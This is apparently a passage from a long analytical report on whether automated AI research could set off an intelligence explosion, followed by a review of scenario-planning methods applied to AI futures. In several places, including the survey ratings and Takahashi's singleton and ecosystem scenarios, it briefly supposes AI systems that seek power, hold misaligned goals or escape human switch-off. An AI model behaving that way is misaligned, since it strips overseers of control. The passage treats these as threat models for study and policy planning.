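Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the most prominent recent paper on the subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use better software in its research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. It concludes that a software-driven explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

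Chan and colleagues base part of their case on the size of the workforce that AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

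This estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than 2026 models. It also counts only the computing needed to run the automated researchers, not what their experiments would use. Still, running costs would have to be hundreds of times higher than assumed for the automated workforce to shrink to the size of the human one.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's examples of drugs and crops show that *β* is positive in those fields. For software, Cunningham and colleagues cite studies by Davidson and Eth and by others, which also found that constant research effort would not make progress accelerate. But a positive *β* does not determine whether *r* is above 1.

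Thorstad's figures for computer chips illustrate the difference. Research effort rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the same period, so *r* was about 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistor count. On these figures, progress would have accelerated dramatically if better chips had increased the supply of chip designers in proportion, but they did not.

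Chan and colleagues point out, however, that studies of this kind count spending on equipment as well as on people. In a software-only explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly constant and only the labour grows, so the relevant *r* is lower than the estimates from these studies.

For AI software, the main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 fitted the equation to data from three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a slowdown in progress.

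Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method and get a lower figure. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs (staff and computing for experiments) both triple every year. Each doubling of inputs then doubles efficiency, so *r* is 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold a year for the initial stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold a year for the whole process. If inputs triple in each case, *r* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

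The range is hard to narrow, partly because Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. If the number of authors grew twice as fast as the real effort, their estimate of *r* would be half the true value. If people in neighbouring subfields did much of the work, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Computing power is a more serious confounder, because it grew rapidly throughout the period the data covers. Some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power and relatively small gains in those that don't. An analyst who credits all of that gain to software will overestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better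 algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the available computing power. They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for, and find, algorithms that suit small scale.

Other omissions would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use tools. The equation also treats a better model as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality, but Chan and colleagues remark that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

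The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Whitfill helped write the original estimates of *r*, the main study of the compute bottleneck and Cunningham's paper, while Davidson and Eth helped write Chan's. A shared mistake about how research works would appear in several of these papers. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers have validated models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, well below the rates that an intelligence explosion could produce. In the limit, the models imply that infinite labour yields infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones and hardware speed is limited.

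### How fast it would go

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of the current pace. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes full automation from the start, a constant *r* and no other bottlenecks.

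The result depends on more than *r*. A *λ* of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that *λ* is at most 1. Halving both exponents leaves *r* at about 1.4 but increases the 17 months to 32. If efficiency also triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years.

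One simplification could instead make the timetable too long. The calculation starts from today's pace of progress, although full automation would replace thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions and could cause a sudden jump in that pace.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. But they can substitute extra thinking for extra chips if they can choose experiments more carefully or learn the same lesson from smaller ones.

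Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu combine research computing *K* and labour *L* into research effort as follows:

*R* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on computing. Suppose that the two inputs start out equal with equal weights, and that automation multiplies labour by a thousand while the chips stay the same:

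| *σ* | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.89 | 15-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

When *σ* is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still *λ* > *β*. When *σ* is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and the condition becomes (1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β*. With equal weights, *r* would have to exceed 2. When *σ* is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort past a fixed ceiling. Growth can then accelerate without limit only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think a negative *β* is implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

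The ceiling on research effort can still be high, depending on *σ*. A thousandfold increase in labour makes research effort 15 times as large if *σ* = 0.89, but only doubles it if *σ* = 0.5. A 15-fold increase would matter a great deal even if it never led to infinite growth.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how companies responded to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace labour with computing should have shifted its spending towards chips. They estimated *σ* at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If that estimate is right, the need for chips would not stop the feedback loop.

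They then counted experiments near the largest scale instead of the raw amount of computing, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the input is raw computing or experiments near the largest scale.

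Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing at every company. This matters most for the estimate of −0.10, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The favourable estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, even though this drop crosses the threshold in their model between an explosion and a ceiling.

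The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. AI companies already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think that further research could improve such predictions, though they accept that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, which could settle more than another regression would. They admit that this would be expensive and, as a cheap substitute, propose asking research managers what they could do with twice the staff or twice the chips.

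### Uneven automation

The equation assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and separates two effects of better software. More efficient software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, while more capable software reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in this model complement one another, so extra copies of an AI cannot make up for a step it cannot perform. The model leaves out computing for experiments and training, so it does not address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

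Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress could produce a "growth spurt" that ends. As in Aghion's argument about bottlenecks, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes in training, the total cost can fall by at most half. Growth can also end because a process is already close to its limit. For example, software that uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making code run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

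An acceleration could also stay within a narrow range of abilities. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, mathematics and programming without improving as fast at work that depends on scarce data or slow real-world feedback. The loop depends only on the abilities that contribute to AI research, so software efficiency could accelerate with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

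Time is another constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the process as a series of rounds in which each AI creates the next, and the time between rounds affects how the series develops. The growth equation instead assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Companies can get closer to this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

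The software model leaves out some feedback loops that would strengthen the effect. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson, Houlden and two other economists worked out in 2026 how such loops combine, and found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even when some tasks resist automation. These loops are slower than the software loop because someone has to build the chips.

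### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure whether the loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities, and the effect of capabilities on research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips.

One estimate sets the return to research at 1 and measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

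The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

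The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and engineers' labour is only one of the inputs to research. The engineers' survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score Cunningham and colleagues used. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Ramez Naam's estimate is similar, at 5 to 10 times.

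But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If the return to research is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the requirement falls from 15% to 8% per point, and a true gain of 9% would already be enough. If the return is 0.8, the requirement rises to 19%. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

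More direct evidence comes from a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping, but the evidence comes from one task and a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements the agents missed.

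In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among skilled generalist forecasters was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such automation would not necessarily accelerate progress. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow down even if the system could build its successor without any human help.

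## The scenario matrix and the morphological grid

The growth equation gives a different future for each set of exponents, and nobody knows the exponents well. With this kind of uncertainty, planners often take a few values for each factor instead of trying to estimate it precisely. They then combine the values and ask how a decision would turn out under each combination. Military planners and oil executives used this method, called scenario planning, long before anyone applied it to AI.

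### Kahn, Wack, Schwartz and Zwicky

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. He studied nuclear war between superpowers, for which there were no past cases to count. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes his scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, much like the synopsis of a play. They persuaded the Air Force that a war could start in many ways and end in many ways, some much worse than others. Kahn insisted that they were not forecasts and saw no need for probabilities in them.

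*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in 1961, advises planners to make scenarios plausible but not to consider only the most plausible ones, because many real events would have seemed implausible beforehand. That advice is hard to reconcile with methods that discard implausible combinations, as the larger grids do.

Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, he believed that scenarios exist to change how managers think, not to predict events. He looked down on "first-generation" scenarios, which only set out alternative projections. Admirers credit his work with preparing Shell for the oil shock of 1973, but scholars dispute whether it caused the company's success. Hughes's review of the method reports that some writers care more about what people learn while building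 scenarios than about how reliable the scenarios are. This makes the method hard to fault, since people may still have learned from a scenario that never comes true.

Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, popularised the two-by-two matrix in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The larger grid comes from Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology. He developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to list possible kinds of jet engine, including some that nobody had yet built.

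### The two-by-two procedure

A planner who builds a scenario matrix goes through five steps:

1. List the uncertain factors that bear on the decision.
2. Rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
3. Choose two that matter greatly, are very uncertain and do not depend on each other, and take two opposite values of each.
4. Write a short scenario for each of the four cells.
5. Test the decision in every cell, and change it if it fails in some of them.

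Planners use the ranking to decide which variables belong on an axis and which belong in the background. The Hudson Institute's *Danger Invites Rescue* sorts variables into those that are genuinely unpredictable, those that are relatively unpredictable and those planners can extrapolate. A steady trend, such as the growth of computing capacity over the next year or so, can go into all four scenarios unchanged.

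A scenario matrix could have the speed of takeoff and the number of leading developers as its axes. A government could use this matrix when considering a law that requires independent safety tests before a company releases a new AI model.

| Cell | What happens | What the law achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, one developer | One company stays ahead for years because its income buys chips that rivals can't afford | Testers have time, but the government may not dare to block its only supplier |
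| Slow takeoff, several developers | Companies copy one another and advance roughly in step | The law works best here, since blocking one model leaves others on sale |
| Fast takeoff, one developer | A company automates its research and reaches superintelligence in months without releasing anything | The law never applies |
| Fast takeoff, several developers | Rivals automate research at about the same time, and each keeps its best models for its own use | The law misses the models that matter most |

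The law fails in both fast cells because it takes effect only when a model is released. A government that noticed this could require tests before a company uses a model for its own research. This requirement would apply in all four cells, though in a fast takeoff the testers would have to finish within days. The matrix is useful if it leads to such a change, and using it this way doesn't require an estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is.

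Planners often develop scenarios without working out what they would need to be able to do in them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticizes *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five possible worlds published by the British government, for concentrating on the worlds rather than on the capabilities the government would need. Planners also need to know which cell they are heading for. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reconsidering a plan. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it had automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumes a long timeline.

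### What the axes leave out

The axes in this example are not really independent. Yudkowsky expected a single project to win because he expected takeoff to be fast, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many firms. If Yudkowsky was right about the connection, a fast takeoff with several developers is very unlikely, and the four scenarios shrink to two or three. Teams choose the axes by judgment, so two competent teams can start from the same list of factors and end up with different scenarios.

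Counting developers also ignores who controls them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, sets out four scenarios: a coordinated global halt, a US national project, private development with little government interference, and a standoff in which countries deter one another from dangerous AI by threatening sabotage. A national project and a private monopoly fall into the same column of the matrix, although a testing law would work quite differently if the government owned the laboratory. A halt doesn't fit anywhere in the matrix, because the matrix sorts scenarios by takeoff speed and a halt involves no takeoff.

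Cells also have no assigned probabilities, and readers tend to supply their own. The procedure doesn't imply that each of four scenarios has a 25% chance, but drawing them as boxes of equal size makes them look equally likely. Kahn could do without probabilities because the Air Force wanted to be ready for every kind of war. A ministry with a fixed budget needs some idea of how likely each scenario is to decide how much to spend on it.

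### The case for scenario planning in AI

Convergence Analysis argues that people who work on AI policy should plan with scenarios because forecasting has a poor record in this field. It cites disagreement among experts and a 2019 tournament in which Metaculus users narrowly beat chance when forecasting AI progress. An earlier analysis of a different set of AI questions found better results. Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The analysis still described AI questions as harder than many others.

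This record is weak support for replacing forecasts with scenario planning, and Convergence Analysis does not propose doing so. A strategy will usually succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, and the planner must then judge which group is more likely. Scenario planning therefore narrows the forecasting problem without removing it. A government that found its law failed only in a fast takeoff, for example, would know it needed a forecast of takeoff speed more than a date for AGI.

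The same essay proposes testing a strategy against a *threat model*, which describes a route to catastrophe that the strategy should block, and a *theory of victory*, which describes a route to lasting safety that it should open. A theory of victory has to keep reducing the risk of catastrophe, because holding it at 1% a year still leaves about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a century.

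Factors can also combine in ways that separate analysis misses. For example, AGI in twenty years may seem safer than AGI in five, but if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, its benefits might make five years preferable. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, chose factors that yield 486 combinations. That was too many to work through by hand, so they mostly considered one factor at a time, an approach that cannot find such effects.

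### The larger grid

Morphological analysis keeps all the factors and uses a procedure to discard combinations. In an example from BlueDot Impact's notes on the subject, ten factors with five values each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 scenarios. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 18 years without a break.

The remedy is to judge pairs of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with five values per factor, each pair has 25 combinations of values to judge, or 1,125 in total. A contradiction between two values rules out every scenario that contains both, which is a twenty-fifth of the grid, or 390,625 scenarios.

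*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios of humanity's future technology, scores each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. The same scale works on a small grid. Let takeoff be slow or fast, let there be one, several or many leading developers, and let control lie with the companies themselves, with one national government or with an international body. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 scenarios and 21 pairs of values, which an analyst might score like this:

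| | One developer | Several | Many | Companies | One government | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast takeoff | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One developer | | | | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Several | | | | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Many | | | | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The four zeros rest on disputable arguments. The analyst assumes that in a fast takeoff the leading developers pull ahead of the rest, that an international body would prevent a fast takeoff, and that neither a government nor an international body could control many scattered developers. The zeros remove seven scenarios and leave eleven.

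If the analyst also removes the combinations containing a pair that scores 1, six remain. In two of them, a single developer goes through a fast takeoff, under its own control or a government's. In the other four, takeoff is slow, with either several developers under any of the three kinds of control or many developers under their own control. Linking the combinations that differ in only one value produces two clusters, one fast and one slow, and each cluster can become a written scenario.

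A fast takeoff produces a single winner in these results because the analyst gave the pair "fast takeoff, several developers" a score of 1, which removed the scenarios that contain it. Hanson would have scored the pair higher and kept those scenarios. Pairwise scoring is useful because it shows which judgement to argue about, and a reader who disagrees can change one number and see which scenarios return.

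A scenario can also make no sense as a whole even when every pair of its values is compatible. For example, a slow takeoff is compatible with several developers and with government control, and one government can control several developers. But a slow takeoff would give developers abroad years to catch up, and one government could then hardly control all the leaders.

A related method, cross-impact balance analysis, requires more information. As *Polyscene* (2026) describes it, analysts judge how strongly each value promotes or hinders every other value, and an algorithm keeps the combinations in which these influences balance. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which uses the method, warns that this kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a coherent narrative.

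Consistency also does not make a scenario likely. A scenario in which AI research stops next year because everyone loses interest is consistent, but hardly anyone expects it. Passing the consistency check does not give each of eleven surviving scenarios a one-in-eleven chance, just as the four cells of a matrix do not each have a one-in-four chance.

### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's fourteen factors

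The most ambitious use of the larger grid for AI is in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which divides the future of AI into 14 factors, called dimensions. Six concern the technology: its capability, how widely it spreads, the speed of takeoff, the kind of AI, what speeds up progress, and when advanced AI arrives. Three concern the main risks and the race between developers. The last five concern control, including who builds advanced AI first, in which region, and under what rules.

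Each dimension has three or four possible values, called conditions. The text gives 47 conditions in all, but the results table lists 46, and only 46 fits the calculation that follows. Four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three give 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations.

Kilian and colleagues then surveyed people at universities, AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), defence and intelligence organisations and groups that study existential risk. They also recruited through online forums and conferences on AI risk. They received 79 surveys that rated how likely each condition was and 42 that rated its impact on society and security. Fewer people finished the impact questions, probably because those called for more speculation. Respondents graded their own expertise. Ratings from those with only basic knowledge varied widely, while ratings from more experienced respondents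 stayed closer to the middle of the scale.

These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI that seeks influence or power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI within 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AI with misaligned goals | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| System failures as the main danger | 0.68 | 0.74 |
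| The US, Europe or close allies get there first | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| International cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A high impact score evidently means harm, since cooperation scored almost the lowest. The arms race and influence-seeking AI stand out because respondents rated them both harmful and likely. Fast takeoff worried respondents most, but they rated it less likely than either kind of moderate takeoff, both of which scored 0.55. A two-by-two matrix with "fast" and "slow" on one axis would therefore have left out the speeds these respondents considered most likely.

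Respondents rated advanced AI confined to a single laboratory or government programme at 0.38, compared with 0.66 for several leading companies in several countries. Kilian and colleagues take these ratings, together with the one for fast takeoff, as a sign that researchers were moving away from the classic picture of one project suddenly pulling ahead. Their network analysis also grouped fast takeoff with centralised AI and slower takeoffs with dispersed AI, so respondents evidently did not treat speed and the number of developers as independent either.

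The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. The three periods for the arrival of advanced AI score 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. Respondents rated each condition separately, and their ratings for the alternatives did not have to sum to 1.

### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues turned the ratings into scenarios by pairing the conditions and averaging their scores. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a "competitive" takeoff, in which governments and companies race openly for AGI, has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. The average does not measure whether two conditions are compatible. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both conditions could not exceed 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if they were independent. Even contradictory conditions can score well above zero. "Low" capability, which means that AI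 hardly improves on the systems of 2022, rules out a fast takeoff, yet the two would average 0.36.

A consistency check should catch such pairs, but it is unclear how many it caught. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself, and 1,120 pairs remained after the check. The 46 conditions form only 981 distinct pairs across different dimensions, so the 1,120 must include repeats or extra items, perhaps the three superintelligence scenarios defined in the appendix.

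The researchers sorted the pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the data, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes. With four clusters, and each condition assigned to the cluster in which it scored highest, they wrote four scenarios:

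| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and scattered innovators explore new approaches | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Technology giants in several countries compete and gain power over governments | 2042–2062 | Society cannot keep up with the pace of change |
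| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Capable behaviour emerges from many interacting AI systems | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals spread through systems that nobody controls |
| Emergence | An arms race leads to a fast takeoff in a secret programme outside the West | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

Respondents' scores make Emergence the least likely and most harmful of the four. But the algorithm grouped pairs by how high they scored, not by whether one condition would lead to another, and the paper describes the clusters as running from the lowest scores to the highest. This helps explain some odd combinations. In Accelerating Change, safety standards are fairly good despite fierce competition, and robots or simulated bodies drive AI progress. Kilian and colleagues welcome such combinations as unusual, but similar scores give no reason to think that the conditions would occur together.

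Convergence Analysis praises the study for reducing millions of combinations to a manageable number, but adds that the scenarios' predictions can be only as good as the expert opinions behind them. That criticism is too mild, because the averaging loses information even if every expert is right. The ratings of single conditions are the more useful result.

Balancing Act's premise that AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022 has already proved false, as METR's time horizons show. Respondents had given that condition a likelihood of 0.27, the joint lowest of all 46 conditions. Most respondents expected the leading developers to be American companies, and in 2026 they are. A fast takeoff, the condition respondents feared most, remains untested.

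### Takahashi's branch points

A tree avoids some of the grid's contradictions, because each question comes up only where earlier answers leave it open. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, describes four outcomes. In the *upper-bound* scenario, machines never become able to act without human instructions. In the *ecosystem* scenario, machines can act without instructions, but their abilities level off before any of them can dominate, and society comes to depend on a network of them that it cannot switch off. In the *multipolar* scenario, domination is technically possible, but treaties or rival agents prevent it. In the *singleton* scenario, one system gains an advantage that nobody can counter.

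Which of these outcomes occurs depends on six constraints, all of which a machine must overcome to become a singleton: limits on its autonomy, its ability to redesign itself, the energy efficiency of computing, how fast it can replace its hardware, its advantage over rivals, and how far apart its parts can be.

Takahashi, for example, assesses the energy constraint by comparing current hardware with a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, over three thousand times as much. Physics therefore allows ordinary devices to compute as much as a brain, but far exceeding that on conventional hardware would take a great deal of energy.

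The constraint on relative advantage bears more directly on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. To beat its rivals reliably, a machine has to predict what they will do. The computing power needed for many prediction problems grows exponentially with their size, so doubling a machine's computing power may let it predict only slightly further ahead. A small lead would then not be enough to dominate. But Takahashi allows that a machine might get a large lead by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up.

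He says he does not aim to predict the future, and he assigns no dates or probabilities to the branches. Even so, his tree is more useful to researchers than a cluster of survey scores, because each fork is a question they could study. It is less useful to governments. He assumes that someone will build any technology that is physically possible and worth the money, so politics plays a part only near the end of the tree.

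### Gruetzemacher's maps

Trees and grids both treat scenarios as separate endings. Gruetzemacher and Paradice's (2019) *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) proposes drawing them as a network, with arrows from each scenario to the ones it leads to. In this method, called scenario network mapping, about twenty people spend several days making a map that typically has 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional methods. Any scenario on the map can be both a result of earlier developments and a cause of later ones.

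In 2009, thirteen specialists met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. They agreed on very little because each tended to favour a route that suited their own research, and the meeting produced a set of milestones with no agreed path between them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice hoped that a network would do better because it can include several rival routes. Perhaps no map could resolve the specialists' disagreement, but a network would record it.

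In some maps, such as *fuzzy cognitive maps*, each arrow has a weight for how strongly one development promotes or hinders another, so a computer can calculate how a change in one development affects the others. *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposes "judgmental distillation mapping", which combines a map of scenarios with probability forecasts.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), from the same research programme, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about five scenarios, each defined by the share of paid human tasks that AI could perform. The 164 people who completed the survey estimated how many years it would take for each scenario to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For the scenario in which AI systems could together perform 90% of tasks, the median estimates were 10, 25 and 50 years. Fifteen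 respondents gave answers that amounted to "never" for at least one scenario.

Those answers give a planner the weights that a cell in a matrix lacks, along with a measure of how unsure the experts were. But each answer covers a single milestone, while a scenario combines several conditions. The answers do not give the joint probability that 90% automation arrives within 25 years, in a world with several leading developers, and under a working treaty.

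## Five futures written for European policymakers

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *Advanced AI* (2025) for policymakers, with particular attention to the EU. Its five scenarios begin in mid-2025 and describe events year by year, giving officials detail that a cell in a grid mostly lacks. Most of the scenarios end between 2028 and 2032, though one has an epilogue that reaches 2196.

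### Nine yes-or-no factors

The Centre for Future Generations started from 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. The team then dropped those that act mainly through other factors, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly follow from them, such as job losses. Nine remained, each with the value yes or no:

| Factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does office tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
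| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
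| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download the trained parameters of a model that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on advanced AI |

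Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. As in other morphological analyses, the team discarded combinations by examining pairs and triplets of values. For example, it ruled out an escalating rivalry without automated research, because governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority if it could not speed up its own development. It also ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead unless an international agreement coordinated development. Where AI could not automate research, the team considered alignment less critical and stopped treating it as a separate question.

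The remaining published rule is based on policy relevance rather than consistency. It excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did not consider such futures unlikely, but thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy, so the final set is deliberately weighted towards harmful outcomes.

Together, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed these mostly by judgement, grouping similar combinations into ten storylines and picking out those it considered essential. It had set aside a shortage of training data and a Chinese move against Taiwan as factors because they act through other factors, but both came back as plot events, and each drives a different final scenario.

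About 20 experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. Their comments led to a substantial change in at least one scenario. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to war, but some feedback suggested a long standoff, so that scenario now has both endings. Several other storylines shared their early years and split at a single event, so the team combined the ten storylines into five scenarios with two endings each.

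The experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Tom Davidson, who helped develop the software feedback model. Any resemblance between the fastest of the five scenarios and their work is therefore not independent support for their work.

The authors say they chose the final five scenarios to be plausible, diverse and thought-provoking. Each scenario had to cover a strategic uncertainty that the others did not. The authors limited the number of endings to ten to avoid overwhelming readers.

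### From a plateau to an intelligence explosion

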